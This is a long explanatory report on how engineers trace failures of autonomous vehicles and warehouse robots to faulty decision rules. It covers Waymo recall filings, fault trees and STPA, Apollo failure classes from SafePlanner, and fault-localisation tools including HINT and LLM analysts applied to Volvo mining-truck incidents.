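The flood case gives Koopman's argument the least support. Waymo lists only one event, imposed its new limits the same day and decided on a recall four days later. It calls those limits "additional", so others were already in place. Waymo's Safety Board took 58 days from the first event to decide on the construction-zone recall and 71 days for the school-bus recall, although the cars already had the school-bus update by then.

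Waymo presents the same record as evidence that its process works. Its Field Safety Committee can restrict driving or order an urgent fix within days, and its Safety Board then decides whether the problem warrants a recall. In June 2026, the company said it had voluntarily restricted its freeway driving while it made improvements, according to FOX6's *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*. A spokesperson said that Waymo's cars had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025).

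That comparison does not address Koopman's point, because a fleet can have a low overall crash rate and still repeat one dangerous mistake, especially if the situation is rare and luck or other drivers prevent a collision. A failed fix for school buses also does not show that the fleet is more dangerous than human drivers. In the Austin incident, five other vehicles passed the same bus.

Events since June support Koopman on the narrower point, since cars entered closed lanes again after a software repair, not just after a temporary restriction. His other criticism, that Waymo recalls cars only after prominent news stories, is harder to assess. He himself notes that correlation is not causation, and a serious incident can prompt both a news story and a recall. He also asks whether faults have become harder to repair because of a move towards end-to-end machine learning, in which one trained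 model does much of the work of separate components. Waymo does not answer this question in its filings.

### What the manufacturer leaves out

The standard recall form has a field for the cause of the defect. Zoox filled in this field for its lane-crossing recall. Waymo left it blank in its school-bus, flood and construction-zone filings, although the company explained some of the causes elsewhere on the form.

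Even the fuller explanations do not identify the decision rule. When Waymo writes that its software "prioritized" one thing over another, it could mean a strict ranking, a weight in a cost function, or a tendency that a neural network learned from examples. An engineer would repair each differently. Adjusting a weight might fail whenever another cost was large enough, and a learned tendency might have no single line of code to correct.

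The filings also omit most of the evidence needed to check the explanation. NHTSA's December 2025 letter shows what an outside investigator would want. Among other things, the regulator asked Waymo for:

- video of each incident, synchronised with the car's planned path, its predictions for other road users, and its speed and acceleration;
- a brief explanation of the decisions that led to each violation, with further views of the perception and planning software if the video did not make them clear;
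- every relevant design change since March 2020, with the reason for it; and
- the tests and analyses the company had carried out, and their results.

An investigator could compare the predicted and planned paths to check whether the software had determined that a waiting car was in the bus's way. The change history could show whether the August release was the first to cause the behaviour. The regression test results might explain why nobody caught it when the prediction method changed. Waymo has publicly described its own checking only as "successful validation".

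A company also decides which incidents belong to a defect. Waymo counted 12 citations. In an email to the company, Tanya Topka, the head of NHTSA's defect investigations office, referred to a letter listing 19 incidents in Austin alone. Both numbers can be correct, because not every incident leads to a citation and violations can have causes other than the one Waymo described. But a narrow definition of the defect makes a repair look more complete, and outsiders cannot check how the company decided which incidents to include.

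NHTSA can heavily fine a company that does not answer its questions, but the answers are not necessarily public. Bot Mutiny reports that the regulator's notice for the 2026 school-bus query marks the total number of incidents as confidential. In its letter, NHTSA also asked how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus. Without that number, a reader cannot work out what share of those encounters the cars handled wrongly, or whether that share fell after the repair.

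## How do analysts link a class of outcomes to one decision rule?

An analyst who has a robot's design, code and logs can look for a faulty decision rule by working down from a kind of harm or up from failed test runs. Working down means asking which command would be dangerous in which situation, and which rule could issue it. This can reveal a dangerous rule before anyone builds the robot, but it doesn't show how often the rule causes trouble. Working up means sorting the failed runs into outcome classes and tracing each class to the rule behind it. This method starts from failures that happened, at least in simulation, so it misses failures the tests didn't trigger.

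### A fault tree for a warehouse robot

In an invented example, a robot carries shelves around a warehouse at 2 metres per second. Where two aisles cross, stacked goods can hide a worker until the robot is a metre away, so the planner slows the robot to 0.5 metres per second before crossings. To save time, the planner skips this slowdown in zones that the warehouse map marks "robots only". A worker walks into such a zone to pick up a fallen box, and nobody updates the map.

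If the warehouse robot reacts and brakes as quickly as the delivery robot, it needs 1.2 metres to stop from full speed, so it hits the worker. It would have stopped in time if it had been moving at 0.5 metres per second.

To draw a fault tree, an engineer writes the unwanted event at the top and breaks it down into causes. Under an AND gate, every cause must occur to produce the event above. Under an OR gate, any one of them is enough. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Fault tree handbook* (1981) became the leading guide to the method, according to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002). For the warehouse robot, the tree might look like this:

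- **The robot hits a worker at a crossing** (AND)
  - A worker steps in front of the robot
  - The robot does not stop in time (OR)
    - The brakes fail
    - The scanner misses the worker
    - The robot arrives too fast to stop (AND)
      - Goods hide the worker until the robot is a metre away
      - The map marks the zone "robots only"
      - The planner keeps up its speed in such zones

The engineer then looks for minimal cut sets, which are the smallest combinations of causes that produce the top event. This tree has three, and each includes a worker in front of the robot. The first adds failed brakes, the second adds a scanner miss, and the third adds the three conditions at the bottom of the tree. Removing any one of those three conditions would prevent the third kind of collision, and the planner's exception is the only one a programmer can delete.

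A fault tree can also yield a probability. Suppose that when a worker steps in front of the robot, the brakes fail one time in a million and the scanner misses the worker one time in 10,000. Goods hide the worker one time in 10, and the map marks the zone "robots only" one time in 100. The exception gets a probability of 1, because it is always in the program. If the conditions are independent, the chance of a collision is

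$$P \approx 0.000001 + 0.0001 + (0.1 \times 0.01 \times 1) \approx 0.0011$$

and the branch containing the exception accounts for about 91% of it. An engineer who listed only parts that can break would leave that branch out and arrive at a figure about eleven times too low. The arithmetic would give no hint that anything was missing.

### The same robot under STPA

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method that starts from commands instead of broken parts. The *STPA Handbook* divides it into four steps. The analyst lists the losses and hazards, draws a diagram of what controls what, identifies the commands that could be unsafe, and works out why a controller might give them.

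In the warehouse, the loss is an injured worker, and the hazard is a robot closer to a person than its own stopping distance. The diagram has the fleet software and its map at the top, the planner below them, and the motors and brakes at the bottom, with sensor readings flowing back up. The analyst then takes each command in turn and considers four ways in which it could be unsafe:

| How a command can be unsafe | "Slow down" at the crossing |
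|---|---|
| Not given | The planner does not slow the robot when a worker is near a blind crossing |
| Given | The planner slows the robot sharply while it is carrying a tall, unstable load |
| Given too early, too late or in the wrong order | The planner slows the robot only after it has entered the crossing |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The planner speeds the robot up again while the worker is still in its path |

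Each entry is an "unsafe control action" and must state the context in which it is unsafe, because designers would not include a command that was always unsafe. The same command can be unsafe to give in one context and unsafe to withhold in another. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), which considers a truck blocking a T-junction, lists both failing to swerve when there is a hazard and swerving when there is none as unsafe actions.

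According to the handbook, the context should describe the real situation, such as "when a worker is near a blind crossing", not what the controller has recorded about it. Writing "when the map wrongly shows the zone as empty" is a mistake because it builds one possible cause into the description and discourages the analyst from looking for others.

The search for the rule comes in the last step. Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, gives analysts sentences to complete, such as "Controller incorrectly believes X because …", and a similar one for a control algorithm that does not enforce something it should. Two completed sentences for the warehouse robot would be:

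- The planner has the zone down as empty because nobody updated the map.
- The planner's rules do not enforce a low speed at every blind crossing because they make an exception for robots-only zones.

The handbook further divides flawed rules into those a programmer implemented wrongly, those specified wrongly from the start, and those that became inadequate as conditions changed. For example, if a fence once kept people out of the robots-only zones, the exception was reasonable until someone took the fence down.

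The analyst can now turn the unsafe action into a requirement that the planner slow the robot before every blind crossing, regardless of what the map shows. Updating the map more often would make collisions rarer but would not change the planner's decision rule.

*A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) describes STPA as similar to fault tree analysis but broader, because it includes accidents in which nothing fails. The warehouse tree also contains such an accident, so the methods differ partly in what they prompt an analyst to look for. STPA's extra prompting takes time. In *UniSTPA*, Kou, Lyu and colleagues (2025) rate fault trees as weak for software but low in cost, and STPA as strong for software but high in cost, based on their own judgement rather than measurements.

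### What published analyses have found

*Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Negri, 2026), a paper from Amazon's robotics division, applies STPA to a warehouse robot much like the invented one. The robot travels at up to 2 metres per second among people. Its baseline design could not detect unfamiliar sensor data or adjust its speed gradually to the level of risk. The safety logic could only let the robot carry on or trigger an emergency stop.

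Negri identified nine unsafe control actions. Six belong to the motion controller, two to the perception software and one to the path planner. In one of the nine, the robot does not slow down within two metres of a person because the design contains no decision rule linking speed to distance. Searching the existing code for a wrong line would not find this defect.

Most of the causes Negri lists involve wrong information in the software, not broken hardware. In one scenario, a warehouse runs 50 robots on a system designed for 20, and the processing delay rises from 22 to 180 milliseconds. At full speed, a robot then travels an extra 32 centimetres before it reacts, although every component still works. *Applying STPA on mixed fleet factory scenarios*, another study of robots in a shared workplace, found that the way the fleet software selects routes can significantly improve safety, so the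 rule that needs changing may be outside the robot.

Negri's analysis lists one unsafe action for the path planner, failing to reroute when an out-of-date map leads the robot into a restricted zone. The only scenario linked to this action is an emergency-stop message lost to radio interference. That could explain why the robot did not stop, but not why the planner was still using the old map. An earlier analysis has a similar gap. *Using STPA in Compliance with ISO 26262 for Developing a Safe Architecture* (2017) identified 27 unsafe control actions in a fully automated vehicle, the first being a failure to send a valid trajectory to motion control. Its example of a cause is that the software does not send a valid trajectory while there is traffic ahead. This adds context but no reason, so an engineer would not know which code to inspect.

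If the planner is a trained model, the last step may lead to the training instead of a line of code. Kou and colleagues analysed a highway driving system made of modules trained together, and followed it from data collection to use on the road. Three of their 14 examples of unsafe actions concern how the system scores or checks trajectories:

- training gives too much weight to fast cruising and too little to safe merging at ramps;
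- an evaluator gives emergency manoeuvres scores that are too high; and
- a validator misses conflicts between trajectories in dense, fast traffic.

For the validator, they suggest three possible causes: a test library without enough complex traffic, too little sensitivity to interactions between several vehicles, and an oversimplified risk model. The analysis does not establish which of these, if any, a real system has.

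Conrad and Schildbach (2024), in *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF*, examined one trajectory planner for highway driving. SOTIF, or "safety of the intended functionality", covers dangers that arise when everything works as designed. Every 50 milliseconds, the planner calculates a trajectory for the next six seconds. The researchers considered two hazards, leaving the lane and colliding, and assumed that all the information reaching the planner was correct. This assumption excludes perception errors, so any hazard must come from the planner, its specification or the software that follows the trajectory.

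Analysts separate a "functional insufficiency", which is a gap in the specification or a technical limit, from the "triggering condition" that activates it. In one example, the insufficiency is a radar whose view is too narrow on bends, and the trigger is a slower car ahead on a bend. In the warehouse, the insufficiency is the exception for robots-only zones, and the trigger is a worker who walks into one. Keeping workers out removes the trigger but leaves the faulty rule in place. Waymo's operating restrictions similarly kept its cars away from roads that might flood.

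Conrad and Schildbach's specification requires the planner to avoid collisions with all obstacles except vehicles behind it in the same lane. If test cars were repeatedly hit from behind after braking, an analyst would check that exception first. It is narrower than the delivery robot's filter, because the planner must still avoid vehicles approaching from behind in neighbouring lanes.

All this depends on the analyst thinking of the right situation. In *Tailoring STPA for SOTIF*, Ahlbrecht, Salem and colleagues trace an injury at a bus stop to a vehicle that left its lane and drove over a kerb, because snow covered the kerb and nobody had designed the vehicle for that. They point out that STPA can account for such conditions but provides no systematic way to identify them. In the case of Waymo's school-bus fault, an analyst could easily list "the car drives on while the bus's signals are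 active" as an unsafe action, but would find it much harder to foresee that a new prediction method would activate an old rule about getting out of the way. Waymo had used STPA and its own hazard analysis for behaviour software since at least 2020, according to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020).

### From 20,635 test runs to 15 classes

Tests can produce combinations that no analyst thought of. SafePlanner, the test system that Kim and colleagues built for Apollo, works up from such results in five steps:

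1. **Find the possible scene changes.** The researchers extracted 80 from Apollo's code, counting those in which the car stays in the same scene. They could test 30, partly because the simulator's map lacked the markings for yield signs, parking and dead ends.
2. **Add another vehicle.** They defined 32 behaviours for it, based on where it starts relative to the car, whether it changes speed, and whether it cuts in, moves out or keeps its lane. Combining these with the scene changes gave 712 starting scenarios.
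3. **Run and vary.** The test system changes the other vehicle's position, manoeuvre and starting speed, then runs each version in a simulator. It scores the runs by the average distance between the two vehicles and by how far the car strays from the centre and direction of its lane. It varies the most promising runs again, a technique called guided fuzzing.
4. **Apply the oracles.** A run fails if it ends in a collision, immobility or a failed mission.
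5. **Group the failures.** The researchers compare what Apollo and the simulator recorded during each failed run.

Of 20,635 runs, 520 (2.5%) failed. The search was designed to favor scenarios likely to cause failures, so this rate does not apply to ordinary driving. In a nine-hour comparison, the search found ten distinct bugs, while purely random testing found four.

For the grouping, Kim and colleagues used the type of failure, the state of both vehicles, the first and last scenes, Apollo's error messages and stop reasons, and a set of internal flags. One flag recorded whether Apollo had calculated a new route. Another, "lane borrow", recorded whether it had decided to use part of the next lane to get past something. Runs with the same combination of these features went into the same group, which produced 156 groups. The researchers then studied the groups by hand and merged those that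 seemed to have the same fault, which left 15 classes. These are eight of them:

| Class | Outcome | What Apollo or the simulator recorded | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 01 Lane borrow | Collision or immobility | Lane borrow true | 68 |
| 02 Nudge | Collision or immobility | Nudge true | 23 |
| 03 Cut-in | Collision | Lane borrow and nudge false; other vehicle cuts in | 20 |
| 04 Stopped vehicle | Collision | Lane borrow and nudge false; other vehicle stationary | 2 |
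| 05 Rerouting at a stop sign | Immobility | New route; scene choice failed; planner error | 48 |
| 06 Rerouting and turning | Immobility | New route; planner error | 50 |
| 07 Turning at an intersection | Immobility or failed mission | No new route; planner error | 88 |
| 12 Changing pull-over target | Failed mission | Emergency pull-over; target position keeps changing | 65 |

Only the first four classes include collisions, and together they hold 113 of the 520 runs. The number of collisions is between 22 and 113, because classes 01 and 02 also include runs in which the car got stuck. In the other 407 runs, the car stopped for too long or did not complete its mission.

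An outcome alone gives an engineer little idea where to look, but adding a flag to its definition narrows the search to the code that sets the flag or responds to it. The warehouse collision could be defined in the same way, as a collision in a zone marked "robots only" after the slow-down was skipped. An engineer can use such a definition only if the robot records the flags, so working down from the harm also helps in deciding what to log. Conrad and Schildbach's planner, for example, reports whether it found the best trajectory, found a merely usable one, proved that none exists, or stopped without an answer. A collision after the first of these results would point towards the costs and constraints, while a collision after the last would point towards the fallback.

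Some of the definitions in Kim and colleagues' table overlap or combine different outcomes. Every run that meets the conditions for class 05 also meets those for class 06, so the count in each depends on which definition the researchers applied first. Class 01 includes both cars that hit something and cars that never started moving. The two outcomes could have one cause, such as a poorly calculated path into the next lane, or two unrelated causes.

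### Eight centimetres too far

One of the failures in class 06 leads back to a single number. The car started in lane 4 of a wide road and had to reach lane 1. Before Apollo plans a change into the next lane, it checks that the two lanes are close enough together. The distance $d$ between their centres must satisfy

$$d < \tfrac{1}{2}w_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}w_2 + b$$

where $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the lane widths on the map and $b$ is a buffer of 0.3 metres. Both lanes were 3.5 metres wide, so the limit was 1.75 + 1.75 + 0.3 = 3.80 metres. The measured distance was 3.88 metres. Apollo therefore treated lane 3 as out of reach and generated no path into it, and it did not notify the driver that it could not change lanes.

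Kim and colleagues call this a configuration error, which suggests that the buffer was too small. The error could also be in the map. Two adjoining lanes, each 3.5 metres wide, should have centres 3.5 metres apart, so a distance of 3.88 metres means either that a 38-centimetre gap separated the lanes or that the map had their widths or positions wrong. Raising the buffer to 0.4 metres would make this test pass in either case, but if the map was wrong, other software that uses it would still get wrong data.

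### Deadlock at a stop sign

A failure in class 05 involves several rules that make sense separately. To stop the car, Apollo places a virtual wall in front of it, and it can remove a stop sign's wall only while it is in the stop-sign scene. The failure happened like this:

1. The car had to change lanes and then turn right at an intersection with a stop sign.
2. The lane change failed, so Apollo calculated a new route. In doing so, it cleared its planning history and chose the scene afresh.
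3. Apollo recognises a stop-sign scene by where the front of the car is in relation to the sign. The front had already crossed the line, so Apollo chose ordinary lane following.
4. The wall was still there, and the lane-following code could not remove it. The car never moved again.

In STPA's terms, this is a stop command that continues too long because the controller's model of the situation is wrong. An analyst might have predicted that kind of failure, but to predict this case they would have had to imagine a new route arriving just after the front of the car crossed the line.

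It is hard to say which decision rule is at fault, because changing any one of three might end the deadlock. A programmer could keep the planning history when the route changes, stop relying on the position of the car's front, or let the lane-following code remove the wall. Kim and colleagues attribute the failure to an error in the logic for choosing the scene. That is reasonable, because Apollo first misclassified the situation at that step, but the other two rules were also necessary for the car to get stuck.

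### Did comfort prevent the car from braking?

Class 04 includes the crash into a stopped vehicle that Kim and colleagues blamed on the comfort-seeking path optimisation. That may not be the whole explanation. By their figures, the car could stop in 6.5 metres at its maximum braking of 6 m/s², which implies a speed of about 8.8 metres per second, or 32 km/h. Apollo reliably detected the vehicle from about 20 metres away. If the car had started braking then, it could have stopped in time at about 2 m/s², a third of the maximum. Either the optimisation allowed only very gentle braking, or the car started braking late. If it started late, the cause could be a rule about when to respond to an obstacle, and changing the comfort setting might not help.

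An engineer could distinguish the two by logging the braking that the planner requested in each cycle. If the simulator can repeat a run exactly, the engineer could also rerun the scenario with a smaller penalty for harsh braking and no other changes. Conrad and Schildbach's planner avoids this conflict by design, because in an emergency it can relax its comfort limits but never the requirement to avoid a collision.

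### When a flag is only a coincidence

A flag can accompany an outcome without causing it. Lane borrow was true in all 68 failed runs in class 01 because the definition of the class requires it. To judge whether borrowing a lane is dangerous, an analyst also needs the number of runs in which Apollo borrowed a lane and nothing went wrong, which is not in the table.

Suppose Apollo borrowed a lane in 5,000 of the 20,635 runs. The 68 failures would then be 1.4% of those runs, below the overall failure rate of 2.5%, and lane borrowing would look fairly safe. If it borrowed a lane in only 1,000 runs, the rate would be 6.8% and the manoeuvre would look suspicious.

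Even a high rate would not prove that lane borrowing causes collisions, because Apollo borrows a lane when something is in the way, and an obstructed road might lead to more collisions whatever the planner does. A better test is to run the same scenario twice, once unchanged and once with lane borrowing switched off. If the car collides both times, borrowing the lane was not necessary for the collision. If it collides only when it borrows the lane, the decision to borrow contributed, though the defect could still be in the prediction or distance that made borrowing look safe.

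The strongest evidence comes from repairing only the suspected defect and finding that the failure disappears. In the warehouse, halving the robot's top speed to 1 metre per second would shorten its stopping distance to 35 centimetres and prevent the collision, but the exception for robots-only zones would still be in the program, and the collisions would return if someone raised the speed again. Deleting only the exception would be a much better test, especially if putting it back made the robot hit the worker again.

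### What the four patches confirm

Kim and colleagues patched four of their 15 failure classes: nudging (02), rerouting at a stop sign (05), rerouting and turning (06), and the changing pull-over target (12). The failures disappeared, and later tests showed no apparent side effects. The four classes contain 186 of the 520 failed runs, or 36%.

For the stop-sign class, the result of the patch may be weaker evidence than it seems. The researchers write that after patching, the cars in classes 05 and 06 changed lanes at the proper time. But the stop-sign deadlock began with a failed lane change. If the lane change now succeeds, Apollo has no reason to calculate a new route at the stop line, and the test no longer reaches the conflict between the scene choice and the virtual wall. The logic error could still be there and cause a deadlock when Apollo calculates a new route for some other reason,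 such as a closed road. A tester could check this by forcing a new route just after the front of the patched car crosses the stop line.

The confirmed classes were also among the easier ones to repair. The researchers explain that configuration and design errors need only small, targeted changes, whereas changing the path optimisation could break situations that Apollo already handles well, and writing missing functions takes a lot of work. They attribute six classes purely to optimisation, including lane borrowing, cut-ins and the stopped vehicle, and patched none of them. Class 02 is therefore the only patched class that includes collisions. For the other 90 runs in the classes with collisions, the researchers based the stated cause on their reading of the code and logs. They also left one design error unpatched, in which the car failed to make an emergency stop in 54 runs.

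All the tests used Apollo 7.0 in one simulator, with one other vehicle travelling in the same direction as the car. They included no pedestrians or cyclists, so the classes don't cover how Apollo treats them. The tests ran 84% of the functions in the planning code that the researchers chose to measure, but only 63% of the possible outcomes of that code's decisions. The researchers left out code that required a different configuration or a scenario outside the study, so coverage of the whole planner would be lower.

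The final grouping also depended on judgement. The same team built the test system, merged 156 groups into 15 and named the causes. Other engineers might have split class 01 or combined classes 05 and 06, which would have changed the number of "root causes" but not the test results.

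## Can software find the responsible code?

In tests on Apollo, software has nearly always identified the component that caused a failure, and for most of the bugs tried it has produced a short list that included the faulty code. The evidence is thin, because the two main studies used at most 17 real bugs between them. Software is better at finding faulty code than at explaining what the code did wrong. If the planner is a neural network, there may be no written rule to find.

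Finding the responsible code by hand is slow. Kim and colleagues had to study their groups of failed runs one by one. *Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing* (Wan, Huai and colleagues, 2024) reports that an experienced researcher can need half a day or more to understand a single simulated run.

### Replace one component and run it again

An engineer can test a suspect component by replaying the failure with a perfect substitute in its place. If the failure disappears, the component contributed to it. In a replay of the delivery robot's collision, the robot still pulls out even when the planner is given the cyclist's true position and future path, because the planner's filter deletes the cyclist before the collision check. Perfect steering doesn't prevent the collision either, so the planner is the remaining suspect.

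A simulator makes such substitutes possible because it already holds the true position and movement of every object. The tool that Wan and colleagues built for Apollo 7.0 can supply perfect perception, prediction and localisation. It can also move the car exactly along the planned trajectory, as if the control software were perfect. Nobody has a perfect planner to substitute, so the tool tests the planner by elimination:

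1. It replaces everything except the planner. If the car still breaks the rule, the tool reports the planner.
2. Otherwise, it replaces the other components one at a time and reports the first whose replacement prevents the violation.
3. It then looks for the moment that mattered. For the planner, this is the first planned trajectory that breaks a driving rule. For any other component, it is the last moment at which switching to perfect output would still have prevented the violation.

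Two runs of the same scenario never match exactly, so the tool pairs moments when the car had nearly the same position, speed and acceleration.

The researchers tested the tool on eight real bugs, seven in the planner and one in perception. It identified the right component and the right message (one output of that component) every time, taking less than four minutes for each planner bug and about 17 minutes for the perception bug. A program that always named the planner would have found the right component for seven of the eight bugs. The roughly 40 faults that the researchers inserted are a better test because most were outside the planner. The tool found the right component for all of them and the right message for all but one.

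Elimination can still give the wrong answer. If a child steps out from behind a van half a metre in front of the robot, no planner can prevent the collision, but the tool will report the planner because replacing every other component with a perfect substitute doesn't prevent it either. If the simulator instead reveals the child behind the van early enough for the robot to stop, the tool may report perception, although no sensor could have detected the child through the van.

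The tool also assumes that only one component is at fault. Wan and colleagues defend this assumption by noting that Waymo's cars could drive up to 18,000 miles between disengagements (moments when a person takes over), so two independent faults should rarely coincide. But faults aren't always independent. In Uber's Tempe crash, the changing labels contributed to the wrong predictions. Perfect predictions would probably have prevented the crash, and correct labels might have too. The tool tries perception before prediction, so if correct labels were enough to prevent the crash, it would report only perception as faulty.

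### From a component to a line of code

Even when engineers know the planner is at fault, they still have a great deal of code to read. In one case, Apollo stopped for two obstacles that were entirely outside its lane. Wan and colleagues compared the lines of code that ran in a failed planning cycle with those that ran in a successful one. This narrowed the search from about 400,000 lines to 53, including the check for whether the car had room to pass. The cause was a fixed sideways clearance setting that could not adapt to the situation.

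The comparison worked because the faulty rule ran only when the car failed. Comparing runs would be less useful for the delivery robot, whose filter also deletes harmless objects on ordinary trips. The same lines of code would run in both the failed and the successful trips.

ROCAS, a tool published in the same year, changes the simulated scene as well as the software. According to *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Shaw, Pennada and colleagues, 2026), it first finds the road users without which the accident would not happen. In the delivery robot's case, it would keep the van and the cyclist and remove a pedestrian across the street. ROCAS then re-runs the accident with changes to find the component whose output first differs from a reference run. It is meant to find a wrong setting. *Hierarchical Fault Localization for Autonomous Driving Systems*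 (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) classes it among methods that work only in simplified conditions or on particular misconfigurations, and that still leave much of the interpretation to people.

Few researchers have worked on this problem. Shaw and colleagues searched for papers published between January 2015 and February 2025 on debugging driving systems, as opposed to testing them. They screened the 2,000 most relevant of 6,641 results and kept 15. Two of these were the bug counts by Garcia and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues. Shaw and colleagues classify only four of the other 13 as tracing a failure back to code, settings or rules.

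Two of those four directly concern decision rules. One looks for faulty parameters in the planner's cost formula. The other looks for wrongly ordered priorities among driving functions, such as lane keeping and pedestrian avoidance, and tries different orders until the failure goes away.

Standard debugging tools help less with driving software than with most programs. They often rely on a crash or error message, which planner bugs seldom produce. Also, nearly every component runs in every scenario, so a list of the code that ran rules out very little.

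### How HINT compares the design with the code

HINT, the tool that Zheng and colleagues built, works from a recording of one failed run and does not repeat it. Language models do most of the reasoning, in five steps:

1. **Find when the rule was broken.** HINT turns each driving rule into a number that is negative while the car is breaking the rule. If the rule is "stay at least 1 metre from a cyclist", the number could be the distance minus 1. At 1.4 metres it is +0.4, and at 0.6 metres it is −0.4. The period below zero is the violation interval, and the search concentrates on the recording around it.
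2. **Describe the scene.** HINT draws the road and vehicles from above. A language model combines the drawing with the measurements in a written description.
3. **Test hypotheses about components.** A model proposes suspects and picks a prepared check for each. The check examines whether the component's output follows from its input, fits what later components did, and makes sense on the map. The model then judges whether any inconsistency caused the failure, was passed on from another component, was a reaction to the problem, or was a coincidence.
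4. **List the tasks that could have run.** HINT uses the code, the configuration files and the recording to leave out tasks that don't fit the failed run.
5. **Compare intention with behaviour.** One model reads only the design documents and describes what a task should do. Another reads only the code and describes what it does. Both fill in the same four fields: the goal, the conditions for acting, the safety limits and the assumptions. HINT compares the two descriptions field by field.

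Keeping the two readers apart matters because a model that has seen the code may assume that whatever the code does was intended.

Zheng and colleagues illustrate the problem with an Apollo bug that a programmer fixed in October 2017. The car came up behind a nearly stationary vehicle and had room to overtake, but it stayed behind. The planner was responding sensibly to a prediction that the other vehicle would move in a way that could block the manoeuvre.

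The error was in a filter in the prediction software. The filter was supposed to remove predictions that a nearby vehicle would change lanes, so that the car would not be overcautious. Instead, it removed any predicted path within a set distance, including the likely one in which the vehicle stayed in its lane. Later code then picked a wrong path from the incomplete list. The repair added a condition so that the filter removed only left and right lane changes.

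Replacing the prediction component would have shown that the fault was there, but not where in its more than 29,000 lines of code. Comparing what the code was meant to do with what it does can narrow the search, because "remove lane changes" and "remove everything nearby" are different conditions. Apollo's filter deletes too much, as the delivery robot's does, but it made the car wait unnecessarily rather than pull out into danger.

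### When a real mismatch scores too low

HINT ranks tasks by how badly the code departs from the design and how reliable the evidence is. The score for a task is

$$S = p_0 + (V - p_0)\,R_g\,R_c$$

where $V$ is the largest mismatch in any of the four fields, with safety limits weighted more heavily than assumptions. $R_g$ measures how well the documents support the intended behaviour, and $R_c$ measures how much of the relevant code the model managed to analyse. The starting value $p_0$ is 1 divided by the number of tasks. HINT discards any task that scores below 0.3.

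Suppose there are 20 tasks, so $p_0$ is 0.05, and the faulty one has a mismatch of 0.8. If both reliability factors are 0.9, the task scores about 0.66 and stays on the list. If the documents barely mention the task and $R_g$ falls to 0.3, it scores about 0.25 and HINT discards it, even though the mismatch is still 0.8. HINT can therefore miss a real fault when the documentation is poor.

When documents are incomplete, a model fills in the missing intention from general knowledge of driving. It can also infer a specific limit from the failure, such as a stopping threshold of at most 12.3 metres. This is a little circular, since a limit inferred from a crash will make the code look wrong. HINT gives less weight to inferred intentions, but it may have to rely on them entirely when a planner's only written specification is a configuration value.

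### What 77.8% means

HINT's main result is 77.8% accuracy on real bugs, meaning that for seven of the nine bugs, the faulty class was among its top five suspects. (A class here is a block of code that groups related functions and data, not an outcome class.) An engineer would still have to read up to five classes and work out which rule to change.

The tests used Apollo 9.0 and a simulator. Five of the nine real bugs were in the planner. The researchers also inserted 63 faults, such as reversed conditions, missing safety checks and wrong thresholds, into the planning, prediction and control software. They compared HINT with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and gave Claude Code the failure record, the design documents and the code. In a second version, they also gave it HINT's diagnostic scripts.

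| Tool | Real bugs: class in top five | Real bugs: function in top ten | Inserted faults: class in top five | Inserted faults: function in top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HINT | 7 of 9 | 7 of 9 | 42 of 63 | 51 of 63 |
| Claude Code | 5 of 9 | 5 of 9 | 18 of 63 | 16 of 63 |
| Claude Code with HINT's scripts | 4 of 9 | 5 of 9 | 35 of 63 | 40 of 63 |

HINT leads on the real bugs by only two or three cases. The inserted faults give stronger evidence that its method helps, though they may be easier to recognise than real mistakes. When the researchers told every tool which component was faulty, Claude Code ranked the right class first for 57% of the inserted faults and HINT for 46%, but HINT did better on the real bugs and on longer lists of candidate classes. All the comparisons used a Claude Sonnet model, and HINT's default was Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so current models might do better with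 or without HINT.

HINT ranked the faulty class first for four of the nine real bugs in the main test. In the paper's test of the tool's separate parts, the full system's result is equivalent to two of nine, and the paper gives no reason for the difference. HINT named the right component for eight of the nine bugs. When it named the wrong one, it mostly confused neighbouring components, especially when an earlier error first appeared in the planner's behaviour.

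The tests also covered only cases in which one known fault led to a failure within five seconds. A robot that reuses a plan during a ten-second manoeuvre could take longer than five seconds to hit something. The researchers did not test HINT on perception faults. HINT assumes that one component is mainly responsible for a failure. The stop-sign deadlock that Kim and colleagues found would be a useful test of this assumption, because changing any of three rules might end it.

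### Mining trucks and incidents nobody can replay

Investigators of a real incident may have only a recording to replay and a short note from whoever noticed the problem. Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues (2026), in *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses*, tried to trace such incidents in Volvo's driverless mining trucks. Their system first finds the few seconds that matter and builds a timeline from the truck's signals and logs. Several language-model analysts then study the timeline separately, using methods that include fault trees and tracing messages through the code. The system ranks an explanation higher if several analysts reach it independently.

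The researchers tested the system on 12 past incidents for which engineers had already found a fix. They compared it with a single agent that used the same model and tools.

| Among the top three explanations | Several analysts | Single agent |
|---|---|---|
| Right module | 11 of 12 | 9 of 12 |
| Right file | 10 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| Right function | 6 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| Median cost per incident | $8.69 | $0.94 |

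Two Volvo engineers who knew the fixes also judged whether any of the top three explanations identified the defect. One accepted an explanation in nine cases and the other in four. In three cases, the system identified a file or module that the fix had changed, but neither engineer accepted its explanation, so finding the right file is not strong evidence that the diagnosis is correct.

In one test, a decision rule caused the software to miss a hazard. A ramp edge represented a drop that the truck had to avoid, but the truck stopped at the edge in some runs and drove onto it in others. The software searched for undrivable ground only when the truck was below a certain speed. When the truck briefly exceeded that speed, the search switched off and the edge disappeared from the software's model of the scene.

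The person who reported the incident noticed the excess speed and blamed the speed control. All three of the single agent's explanations followed that theory. In the larger system, only one analyst sees the reporter's theory, and the others get a neutral description of the symptoms. One of those others traced the excess speed to the suppressed search. The system ranked this explanation third because no other analyst had reached it.

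A safety check stopped another truck that was tilting with its dump body raised. After a remote restart, the truck finished dumping at the same angle. The restart had created a new safety check that reported "safe" until a short timer ran out, and the truck finished before then. Four analysts found this cause, including the one who had set out to test the reporter's different theory. The system ranked this cause first.

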